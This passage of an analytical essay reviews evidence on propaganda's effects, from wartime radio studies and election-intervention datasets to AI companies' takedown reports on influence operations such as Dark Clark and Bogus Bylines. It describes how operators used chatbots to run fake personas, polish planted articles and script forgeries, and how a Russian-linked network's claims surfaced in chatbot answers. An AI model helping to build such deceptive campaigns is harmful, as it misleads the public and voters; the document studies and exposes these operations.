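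Both methods show who could have listened, but only some of those people did. Researchers therefore calculate a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their behaviour among listeners who were not already behaving that way. Suppose a signal brings in 40 extra listeners for every 100 voters in a village. If two of the 40 would have voted anyway for the party the station supports, the broadcast could persuade the other 38. If the party gains two votes, the persuasion rate is 2 ÷ 38, or about 5 per cent.

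### The BBC in Italy and Germany

During the German occupation of Italy, the BBC's Italian service, known to listeners as Radio Londra, broadcast news and encouragement, along with coded messages for the partisans. The BBC could use a phrase such as "The hen laid an egg" to tell a particular band when to expect an arms drop.

Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020), in *War of the Waves*, used sunspots and the seasons to predict how well 5,873 Italian municipalities could receive the BBC in each month around their liberation. There were no monthly records of partisan activity, so they counted incidents in which German or Italian fascist forces killed people in response to resistance. The average municipality had about one such incident every twenty months. When the signal was one standard deviation stronger, the number of incidents rose by about three times that average.

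Before the researchers allowed for fixed differences between municipalities, a better signal went with less violence, the opposite of the final result. This was because northern towns had the best reception but were furthest from most of the fighting. The researchers also replaced the real sunspot record a thousand times with records from 1947 to 2017, and the false signals almost never produced an effect as large as the real one.

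Even so, the threefold rise is probably exaggerated. The standard deviation covers all the differences in signal, including those between the far north and the area south of Rome, but the estimate comes from the much smaller changes left after removing differences between places and between months. In a statistical model better suited to rare events, the rise was nearly twice the average.

One of the study's checks is also less reassuring than it looks. The BBC should not have affected killings unrelated to the resistance, such as those by retreating troops, and the study found no significant effect on them. But the estimate for those killings, about 2.1 times the average, is almost the same as the 2.3 times for reprisals in the strict sense, only less precise. Some of the BBC's apparent effect could come from something else that varied with the signal, perhaps the local course of the fighting.

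The study concludes that the BBC mainly helped people who were already partisans to coordinate with the Allies. Persuasion ought to build up over time, but signal quality in earlier months made no difference. The effect was larger close to liberation, when news of Allied movements was most useful. It was smaller where the Allies were bombing German-held infrastructure, perhaps because the BBC had told partisans to keep away. Stations that broadcast only propaganda, whether fascist or Allied, had little effect, though their signals varied less, which made any effect harder to detect. In an article from Bocconi University, co-author Guido Tabellini concluded that media can help a resistance "through the provision of key information necessary for coordination" as well as by winning people over.

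They also found no link between wartime reception and votes in the elections of 1946, 1948 and 1953. This is weak evidence against persuasion because the margin of error is very wide. Each extra decibel of signal could have changed the far-left vote in 1946 by anywhere from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of nearly six, when the average share was 17 per cent.

Germany had no partisan bands for radio broadcasts to direct, so a study there comes closer to testing persuasion. In *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020) collected the cases of almost 2,000 people tried in 1943 and 1944 by the People's Court, the Nazi court for political crimes. The defendants' offences ranged from defeatist remarks to involvement in the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. The study matched the cases to 936 towns and cities and estimated how well each could receive the BBC's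 medium-wave transmitters in south-east England.

The broadcasts reached people and seem to have changed what they believed. In the spring and summer of 1945 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey questioned over 3,700 Germans in 34 cities. A signal one standard deviation stronger made people about 10 per cent more likely to say they had listened to London, and 22 per cent more likely to say that their own government's information had been biased. Germans had reason to tell American interviewers this, as prisoners had before them. But people in towns with poor reception had the same reason, so a wish to please the interviewers can't easily explain the difference between towns.

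The effect on resistance was tiny. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 0.32 per cent more resistance, and there is only weak evidence that the difference was not due to chance.

The BBC seems to have mattered more in towns that the Allies were bombing. Strong winds shortened the bombers' range, so which towns they hit depended partly on chance. Doubling the weight of bombs raised the number of new resistance cases by 8.3 per cent in the towns with the best BBC reception, but had no clear effect in those with the worst. The authors suspect that bombs and broadcasts reinforced each other, because Germans who heard from London that they were losing the war could see the evidence outside. This is close to Streatfield's view that events did more than propaganda to convince the Germans, though here propaganda may have helped people interpret the events.

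Better reception could also have led to more prosecutions even if people in those towns were no more hostile to the regime, because spreading news from enemy stations was itself a crime. When the researchers controlled for the number of arrests, their estimate of the effect of bombing hardly changed. They also calculate that better BBC reception could have produced the same amount of resistance with a quarter less bombing, saving 112,000 lives. This holds only if the sole purpose of the bombing was to encourage resistance, but it also drew guns and fighter planes away from the front.

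The figures for Italy and Germany do not show that BBC broadcasts brought liberation or defeat any closer. In Italy, the measurable result was more reprisals, which is evidence that the partisans were active but not that they shortened the war. Germany had no uprising, which Adena and her colleagues attribute to the ruthlessness of the Gestapo, the secret police.

### Foreign stations with unintended effects

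A foreign broadcast can change how people vote without helping the broadcaster. After the 1991–95 war between Croats and Serbs, villagers in eastern Croatia could still pick up Serbian public radio, which was full of Serbian nationalism. The station was meant for listeners in Serbia, but many Croats also listened, partly to hear singers they remembered from Yugoslav days.

For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (2012), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues took a portable radio to 139 villages near the border to find out which could receive the Serbian stations. They also calculated the signal in 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. In a small street survey, 78 per cent of people who said they could get Serbian radio admitted listening at least occasionally.

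In Croatia's 2007 parliamentary election, extreme nationalist parties won about 2.6 percentage points more of the vote in villages where people could hear Serbian radio. That is a large gain, since the biggest of these parties won only 5 to 8 per cent in the region. Moderate nationalists lost votes in the same villages, so some of the gain probably came from people who already supported nationalist parties. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" was also more common there. The estimated persuasion rate was 3 to 4 per cent, at the low end of estimates for media that reach their intended audience.

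Nationalism could also have been stronger near the border, where the signal was stronger. In the 139 villages, however, reception did not depend on distance from the border or on how badly the village had suffered in the war. Hungarian radio, which hardly any Croats understood, had no effect on votes, and neither did the two popular Croatian stations. In a separate experiment, 80 Croatian students at the university in Vukovar, a town that the war had devastated, listened to radio recordings. Students who heard Serbian radio mixed with Croatian radio became more hostile to Serbs than students who heard only Croatian radio, and Serbian public radio had a bigger effect than a more neutral private station. Hearing Serbian radio did not significantly raise the students' support for extreme parties, but 80 students are too few to detect a modest change in votes.

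The largest extreme nationalist party won only one seat in the country, so the broadcasts did not change who governed Croatia. The villages that could hear Serbian radio had only a small share of Croatian voters. If they had 5 per cent of the electorate, for example, a gain of 2.6 points there would have added 0.13 points nationally. Serbia gained nothing either, since the only clear beneficiaries were politicians who hated Serbs. If a Serbian agency had run the station to influence Croats and commissioned this study, it could still have truthfully reported that its broadcasts moved votes.

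West German television also backfired. Most East Germans could watch it, but the signal did not reach the valley around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in a 2009 study and found that watching it made East Germans more content with their communist government, mainly because the programmes were entertaining. There is better evidence from Russia that a foreign broadcaster got what it wanted. According to Gagliarducci and his colleagues, a 2016 paper by Garcia-Arenas found that the American station Radio Liberty had increased the vote for Boris Yeltsin in the 1991 presidential election, though he won by about 40 points and would have won without the station's help. Garcia-Arenas compared average reception between districts, not changes within them, so other differences between the districts may account for some of the result.

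### Radio under the listeners' own government

The largest effects come from domestic stations, which usually had the state's backing. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that radio reduced the Nazi vote between 1930 and 1933, when its political news was mostly hostile to the party. The effect disappeared in 1933, when Hitler took over the stations. Nazi radio then helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. It was most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places without one.

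Nazi radio may have helped to keep German soldiers fighting. *Propaganda and Combat Motivation* (Barber and Miller 2019) combines records of soldiers' combat performance with estimates of how well their home districts could receive Nazi radio. Soldiers with more potential exposure were more likely to win decorations for valour, even after adjusting for their social background, how urban their districts were and how much combat they had probably seen. Medals depend on officers' recommendations as well as on courage, and officers may have been readier to recommend men who talked like convinced Nazis. The result is still useful in the dispute over why German soldiers kept fighting. Shils and Janowitz thought comradeship mattered far more than ideology, but their evidence came from prisoners and could not show whether men from districts with good radio reception had fought harder.

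Rwanda is the case people cite most often as proof that radio can incite killing. In 1994 Hutu extremists and those who joined them murdered at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a private station close to the extremists, called the Tutsi cockroaches and urged listeners to take part. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) compares 1,065 villages where reception varied because of Rwanda's hills. It measures violence by the number of people later prosecuted in gacaca courts, community courts that tried most of the suspects. It attributes 51,000 perpetrators, about a tenth of the total, to the station. It also finds that the broadcasts increased militia violence in neighbouring villages that could not hear them, and by more than in the villages that could.

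Scott Straus had already challenged the usual account of RTLM in a 2007 article on Rwanda's "radio machete". He argued that the station's signal did not reach much of the country and that its most direct calls to violence mostly came after the killing had started. Most of the convicted perpetrators he interviewed in prison said that local officials or other men had recruited them in person, often with threats, and few blamed the radio. He concluded that RTLM had some effect, but only in combination with a war, a state that organised the killing and pressure from neighbours.

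These findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Straus disputed only that radio had been a primary cause, which is compatible with RTLM accounting for a tenth of the perpetrators. The studies differ most over how far to trust perpetrators' own accounts. A man who joined because his neighbours came to his door might be right that he had not been listening to RTLM, but his neighbours might have been. Yanagizawa-Drott's result for nearby villages is consistent with this kind of indirect effect, which interviews would miss because people cannot report causes they do not know about. The statistics may undercount perpetrators where the killing was most thorough, because gacaca courts needed witnesses and few may have been left.

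None of these domestic stations is an influence operation in the usual sense. RTLM's listeners knew who was speaking and could see soldiers and officials doing what the radio recommended. A foreign operator would lack that support, so these effects are probably close to the most that radio can achieve.

### Counting elections and overthrown governments

Some political scientists have listed every known case of foreign intervention and asked how often it succeeded, rather than measuring one broadcast closely. One of them, Dov Levin, searched for cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately tried to help one side win a national election. He found 117 cases, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. That is about one in nine of the competitive elections for national executive office in the period.

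In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Levin compared elections in which a great power had intervened with other elections, allowing for factors such as the state of the economy. Intervention raised the vote share of the side it favoured by about three percentage points on average. If all three points came from the main opponent, the gap between the two sides would change by six points.

To work out from the average shift how often intervention changed the winner, a researcher would need to know how many of the favoured candidates would otherwise have lost by less than the shift. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the 117 elections would have been within six points without intervention, and that the favoured side would have lost half of those. Intervention would then have changed the winner about a dozen times, or in one election in ten. A different assumption about how close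 the elections were would change this figure considerably.

Levin also found that open help worked better than covert help. A great power acting openly can promise aid, threaten to withdraw it or announce a concession, and every voter can take that into account, whereas secret campaign funding and smears are limited to a scale that can be hidden. Voters may resent open help, but Levin argues that great powers intervene with the cooperation of politicians inside the country, who know whether open support would embarrass them. Governments therefore tend to help openly when the public is likely to welcome it, and secretly when it is not. Part of the advantage of open help may come from the elections in which governments use it, so the finding does not prove that a covert campaign would have won more votes if it had been open.

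In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to replace a foreign government during the Cold War, of which 25, or 39 per cent, brought the side that Washington supported to power. The methods ranged from backing armed rebels and coups to secretly funding political parties. She has written that in the 16 cases where Washington tried to influence elections, the side it backed won about three-quarters of the time. However, those parties included Japan's Liberal Democrats and Italy's Christian Democrats, which had strong support of their own and might have won most of their elections anyway.

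None of these figures is suitable as a base rate for propaganda, because a single entry in Levin's or O'Rourke's data can combine money, advisers, threats, weapons and posters, and the measured effect is that of the whole package. *From Panic to Policy* likewise mentions covert smears alongside public threats, promises and campaign donations when discussing evidence that foreign interference can affect election results. No statistical model could separate the effect of the scare campaign in Chile from that of the CIA's other help to Frei using one election result, for example. That would require a dataset with enough operations that used words alone, and those are rare.

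O'Rourke's rate also has no counterfactual. Some of the 25 governments would have fallen without American help, and weak governments were tempting targets. Both datasets leave out operations that nobody detected, whether they succeeded or failed.

### Why reviewers say that operations work

The Carnegie Endowment concluded that influence operations are effective, based on 82 studies that Laura Courchesne, Jacob Shapiro and colleagues had gathered for a review. They started with 16 articles, then added studies those articles cited and studies that cited them. Most of the studies found an effect in the intended direction. Other researchers have looked for effects from foreign social media posts and found none, which seems to contradict these results.

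The review and the re-analysis of the 82 studies mostly measure different things. In the review, a campaign counts as working if it has any detectable effect. The re-analysis sorted the studies by the size of the effects they found, partly by judgement because they report effects in different units.

| Size of effect | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| None to small | 5 |
| Small | 34 |
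| Small to medium | 12 |
| Medium | 13 |
| Medium to large | 9 |
| Large | 4 |

More than half the studies found at most a small effect. A persuasion rate of 3 per cent, like the one in Croatia, counts as a success by the review's standard.

The 82 studies cover much more than foreign propaganda. Twelve concern health, including one about a local newspaper's campaign on the measles vaccine, and only a few look at operations by one country against another. The long-term findings are about newspapers, radio and television, not social media. Listening to one station every evening for ten years probably has some effect, but this doesn't help much in predicting the effect of a few dozen posts that a user scrolls past in a single month.

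Publication bias probably explains part of the gap too. Journals are more likely to accept a study that finds radio caused violence than one that finds no effect, and researchers may not submit the latter. Nobody has a good way to count the unpublished studies. Researchers also tend to choose famous cases, such as Rwanda and Nazi Germany, because they already suspect that propaganda mattered there. The typical effect across all broadcasts is therefore probably smaller than the typical published effect.

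### What a signal map leaves out

These studies have two large advantages over the sponsors' own reviews. They include people who were out of range of the broadcasts, and most use records kept for other purposes, such as vote counts and trial papers, as evidence of behaviour. The researchers had career incentives, but they had not written the broadcasts, and others can check their calculations. If the Psychological Warfare Division had been able to compare surrender rates in units that leaflets reached and units that they missed because of the wind, it could have estimated the leaflets' effect and relied much less on arguments about prisoners' motives.

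Comparisons between places cannot detect effects that were the same everywhere. If RTLM emboldened the officials who organised the killing across the whole country, villages with and without a signal would both have suffered, and the comparison would show no effect. News also travels from listeners to non-listeners, which makes the two groups more alike. Adding up local gains can also exaggerate the national gain, because a gain in one village may come with a loss in another, for example if a party moves its canvassers to places where radio has already made voters more receptive.

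Competition between stations also matters. Rwandans had only one other major station in 1994, the state's own, and it also supported the killing. Germans risked prison for listening to anything but Nazi radio. In Croatia people could choose among many stations, and the persuasion rate there was low, though one case isn't enough to establish that competition was the reason. Most voters today have far more choice than Rwandans had in 1994, and a foreign operator has to win their attention before it can persuade them.

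The studies provide the least evidence on secrecy. The BBC, Radio Liberty, Serbian public radio and RTLM all broadcast under their own names. None of the studies covers a black station like Delmer's, although the same calculation could be made from its transmitter's site, power and frequency. The evidence on whether hiding the source helps therefore still comes from Levin's comparison of open and covert help and from the wartime testimony.

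## What takedown reports show about current operations

Historians waited decades for files on Delmer's stations and the AIDS story. Operations now become public much sooner because companies look for them on their own services and publish what they find. In a takedown report, a company describes the accounts it has removed, names the probable operators if it can, and estimates how far their material spread. Facebook and Twitter began publishing such reports after the 2016 American election, and AI companies followed in 2024.

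### The Breakout Scale

The early reports mostly counted accounts, posts and followers. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo, who then led investigations at the network-analysis company Graphika, proposed comparing operations by how far they had spread. Investigators rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve, so they can't judge whether it has succeeded. Nimmo therefore used only what anyone can observe once a post appears, such as which communities share it and who repeats it.

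| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream media |
| 5 | Repeated by high-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates |
| 6 | Triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

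If fifty fake accounts on X share a cartoon only among themselves, that is Category 1. If they also post it on Facebook and nobody else notices, it is Category 2. If football fans on X and a parents' group on Facebook start sharing it, it is Category 3. It reaches Category 4 if a newspaper prints it, Category 5 if a candidate repeats it, and Category 6 if a minister changes a rule because of it.

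The categories don't measure audience size. A video with ten million views inside one community on TikTok would be in Category 1, while an article that 300 people read in a small newspaper could be in Category 4. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) says an advantage of the scale is that analysts can use it "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted". The first five categories describe exposure. Category 6 comes closest to describing an outcome, but it also includes calls for violence that nobody obeys. An operation could reach Category 6 because a government overreacted to a story few people believed.

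### Two years of low ratings

Nimmo joined OpenAI in 2024, and the company has used his scale since its first report on influence operations. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the operators' audiences. These are some of the company's ratings since then.

| Date | Operation | Apparent origin | Category |
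|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The first five operations | Russia (two), China, Iran, Israel | None above 2 |
| August 2024 | Storm-2035, on the American election | Iran | Low 2 |
| June 2025 | Helgoland Bite, on German politics | Russia | High 2 |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines, comments | Iran | 2 |
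| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines, articles | Iran | 4 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | 5 |

Helgoland Bite is typical of the second category. By OpenAI's count it had 1,755 subscribers on Telegram and over 27,000 followers on X, but there was little sign that real people were sharing its posts.

The two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) did worse. Staff at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients probably ran the first, which OpenAI called Data Center Bandwagon. They posed as Americans and posted comic strips blaming data centres for high electricity bills, next to links to genuine news stories. The people behind the second, Tech and Tariffs, ordered cartoons about American trade policy that could show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One of them called the accounts a "water army",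 a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with comments. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI did not rate the data centre campaign separately but found no meaningful breakout.

In their own work reports, the operators described a more ambitious plan to build believable personas out of lifestyle posts, keep spare accounts in reserve, and test topics and audiences with Facebook advertisements. A campaign following this plan would get a low rating in its first year whether or not it later worked.

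OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a street address in Israel. Its website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and ranked countries by a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site credited one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. An article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition" because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. Few people saw those posts, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

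A takedown doesn't always end an operation. OpenAI first exposed Stop News, a Russian operation, in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI (2025) described it making short videos and promoting a brand called Newstop Africa, sometimes in articles that listed the brand beside legitimate news outlets. A count of operations could therefore include Stop News once or twice. The same people were also producing ads for unlicensed online gambling, which suggests they work for a marketing firm that sells propaganda as a sideline.

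### Dark Clark

The highest ratings came in October 2026 with OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on two campaigns that hid behind invented people and organisations. OpenAI named the Russian campaign after "Mia Clark", the fictitious head of the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Russians writing as Clark hired real researchers in the region, who apparently believed they were doing honest work. The centre produced more than 60 articles, according to Lautman (2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The campaign's main target was Ukraine, which work on Indian migrants does no obvious harm. The operators may have wanted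 a respectable name to use later.

The campaign's cruder work had more visible results. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes fakes in Ecuador and Bolivia. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians, and in March Lupa Media's fact-checkers investigated a TikTok video falsely claiming that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In Bolivia, during protests in May, the operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee warning that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

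In the case that received the Category 5 rating, the operators reported emailing schools in Peru that May from an address that seemed to belong to Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, though some Ukrainians honour him for his fight for independence. Some schools apparently complied and sent back photographs. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) confirms that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish news site then took up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

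Outsiders can verify most of the later links in this impressive chain. But the politician who wanted the ban was hardly neutral before the story reached him, and there is no evidence that Poland or Peru changed any policy. Nobody surveyed Peruvian parents about their views of Ukraine before and after the story spread.

Analysts could also disagree about the rating. One could defend Category 6 because a school event held on forged orders and a government denial are both concrete actions. A stricter analyst might think one politician is not enough for Category 5.

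AI played a small part in this. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unnamed superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. They also used it to translate and edit texts, and to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that they were "trying to use AI to create a shortcut" and that doing so helped get them caught.

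### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian campaign depended more on AI. Between July 2025 and October 2026, its operators published or syndicated almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They wrote under the names of seven invented journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their long articles and draft pitches to editors.

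OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters identified some of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors on the website of the London-based Middle East Monitor. Another persona posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can publish without review. Linvill thought that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would print.

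The same operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which received almost no likes or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4. It thought a commercial firm working for a client was probably responsible, but could not identify the firm.

### Newspapers and fake accounts

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the company concluded that operations that get their content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

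A new fake account has no followers, and nobody has a reason to believe it. A newspaper already has readers who trust it to some degree, and reporters and politicians among them may repeat what they read. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that in the first five operations, AI had increased the volume and improved the translations but had not solved the problem of distribution. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI again attributed an operation's reach more to the popularity of the accounts that posted the material than to the use of AI.

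The scale itself produces part of this pattern, because it puts any operation that gets into mainstream media in Category 4. The ratings alone therefore cannot show that newspapers reach more people than fake accounts do. Bogus Bylines offers better evidence, because the same people used the same tools on the same war and only the articles found an outlet. Even there, Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that is how many people could have seen an article, just as the number of leaflets dropped was the number German soldiers could have picked up.

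If AI mainly helps operators get their articles past editors, its effect will depend on how many editors accept unsolicited articles from strangers. Operators can also pay for placement. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation had placed Spanish-language articles hostile to the United States in Latin American newspapers, some as sponsored content.

### What other companies have found

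Meta removed about 20 new covert operations during 2024, a year of elections in dozens of countries, and concluded that generative AI had given the operators only small gains in productivity and content generation. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, published in November 2025, covers nine continuing operations, some linked to Russia and China. All nine used AI, mostly to mass-produce poor material, including unconvincing synthetic newsreaders, and real users mostly ignored it. Both reports cover tools much weaker than today's, so their conclusions about quality are probably more out of date than their conclusions about reach.

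In April 2025, Anthropic found a different kind of operation, a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for several clients. The operators used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write comments and to decide when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but that doesn't seem to have been the goal, since the operators were building long-lasting accounts with moderate political views.

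The Breakout Scale handles such an operation badly, because a persona that spent a year becoming a trusted member of a local group would stay in Category 1 or 2 even if it persuaded half the members. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale suits operations seeking virality. It proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and information inside AI models. The last of these matters because some operators may now be writing for machines. A site in the Pravda network, a large group of Russian-linked websites, regularly copied Helgoland Bite's posts word for word. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. An academic test later that year found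 a much lower rate, about one answer in twenty.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Influence operations are one of its seven areas of harm, and the users Anthropic caught included state propaganda institutions. Only one case in the report, an illicit attempt to train another model on Claude's output, involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. In one hacking case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data from about 200 organisations. Propagandists could use the same method, but a hacker knows immediately whether the data has arrived, while an agent running a thousand personas could learn from likes and replies but not from vote counts. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treats it as an open question whether campaigns with more and better AI material change public opinion.

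### Romania's annulled election

People most often cite Romania as proof that an online operation has changed an outcome. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election with 22.9 per cent. Elena Lasconi came second with 19.2 per cent, and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the run-off by fewer than 3,000 votes. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending and had become famous largely through TikTok.

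On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the result. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, the court annulled the whole election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI.

The intelligence services described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who paid promoters $381,000 in a month. They compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere and described Romania as a target of Russian hybrid attacks, but they gave no direct proof that Moscow had run the campaign. They focused mainly on paid influencers and coordinated accounts, not AI.

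Parts of this account soon came into question. The investigative site Snoop reported that month that the National Liberal Party, Iohannis's own former party, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The party admitted hiring an agency but denied meaning to help him. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. According to documents that the US House Judiciary Committee released in 2026, TikTok told the European Commission it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to the campaign. Romanian prosecutors, who sent Georgescu for trial in 2025, maintain that Russia waged a large online campaign. By then Meta had removed a network of 658 Facebook accounts that targeted Romanians, and had traced it to Romania.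 Most of the network's comments got no response from real people.

An operation would have had to supply about 350,000 votes, or 3.8 per cent of the total, to put Georgescu in the run-off, because that was his lead over Ciolacu. This is slightly more than the average shift Levin found for interventions by great powers, so it is possible, but nobody has measured how many votes the TikTok campaign moved. Georgescu may also have gained from anger at both governing parties and from the court's decision in October to bar another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă. In the repeat election of May 2025, when the authorities were watching closely, George Simion, whom Georgescu supported, won 41 per cent in the first round. The annulment had angered many voters by then, but a fortnight of paid videos is unlikely to have created so much support. Simion lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

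Romania ended up with a different president because judges annulled the election in which Georgescu had won the first round, and officials kept him out of the next one. The evidence for this is clear, but the evidence that foreign persuasion put him in front is weak. The operation would still be in Category 6 of the Breakout Scale, because the state's response counts as part of its impact. The operation failed if its sponsor wanted Georgescu in office, but if the aim was to make Romanians distrust their elections, the court's decision may have contributed more to that than the videos did.

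### Reports to the boss

OpenAI could read what Dark Clark's operators were telling their superiors, and warned against believing the successes they reported. The operators had claimed credit for a false story that President Javier Milei of Argentina had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Lautman notes that investigators had already linked both to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the influence work of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner Group. OpenAI couldn't establish whether the operators belonged to Politology or were claiming credit for its work.

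The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, exaggerated on a larger scale. According to the US Justice Department, it helped run Doppelganger under the direction of the Russian presidential administration. The operation copied the websites of news outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and filled them with invented articles. In September 2024 several European news organisations published leaked files in which the agency claimed to have produced almost 34 million comments in the first four months of the year. OpenAI rated none of the five operations in its May 2024 report, including Doppelganger, above Category 2. OpenAI could judge only the activity it had found, but the gap between its rating and the agency's claim is still striking.

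The political scientist Thomas Rid, writing about the files in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that the agency misled its funders. It collected Western press coverage and official warnings about its work and presented them as proof of success. PWE did something similar with German denials of its rumours. The agency counted output and publicity, while Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for events. Their claims were easier to check, and in Peru some of them were true. Takedown reports give such operators new material to cite, and a Category 5 rating from OpenAI would help them claim success to Moscow.

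### Interrogators and investigators

Companies now collect counterparts to Herz's six kinds of wartime evidence and to PWE's come-backs, except for the kinds that came from talking to the audience.

| Wartime evidence | Nearest present equivalent | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflets that prisoners were carrying | Views and followers | Exposure |
| What prisoners remembered and thought | None in most reports | Belief |
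| Soldiers discussing a leaflet favourably | Replies and shares by real users | Exposure and some belief |
| Prisoners' accounts of their surrender | None | Behaviour |
| Enemy replies and copies, and rumour come-backs | Press stories, fact-checks, official denials | Exposure |
| Captured documents about enemy morale | None | Belief |

Platform investigators can read the operators' instructions, drafts and progress reports, which for Delmer's stations became public only after decades. They are therefore good at establishing who did what. But they can't question the audience, whereas Herz could ask a prisoner whether he had believed a leaflet, and also had some of the target's own files. As a result, investigators know less about belief and behaviour than the Psychological Warfare Division did in 1944, even though the division's prisoners had reasons to flatter it.

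The Bolivian government's denial is a come-back in PWE's sense. It proves that the story about the water supply reached officials who thought it worth answering, but not that anyone in La Paz stored water because of it. The companies have improved on PWE in one respect, since they also publish operations that failed.

### Which operations appear, and who rates them

Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, observed that what people knew about influence operations came largely from data held by social media companies. AI companies have since become a second source, but they catch only operators who use their products. The Chinese strategy of "cyber special operations" that OpenAI described in 2026 favours Chinese open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers, where no company can read the prompts. Other operators switch between companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting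 malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to the people behind one of OpenAI's own earlier cases. Sharing information helps, and CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes how Meta removed accounts linked to the Burke Institute after hearing from OpenAI.

Careless operators are also more likely to be caught. Dark Clark came to light partly because its operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which let OpenAI learn about forgeries that had needed no AI. If better operators escape detection, the average rating is too low. But companies don't publish every case they find. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, and that selection would tend to raise the average rating.

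Early removal also lowers the ratings. Nimmo told KPBS (2025) that OpenAI had largely disrupted the latest operations early, before they reached large audiences of real people. Nobody knows how many would have grown if left alone.

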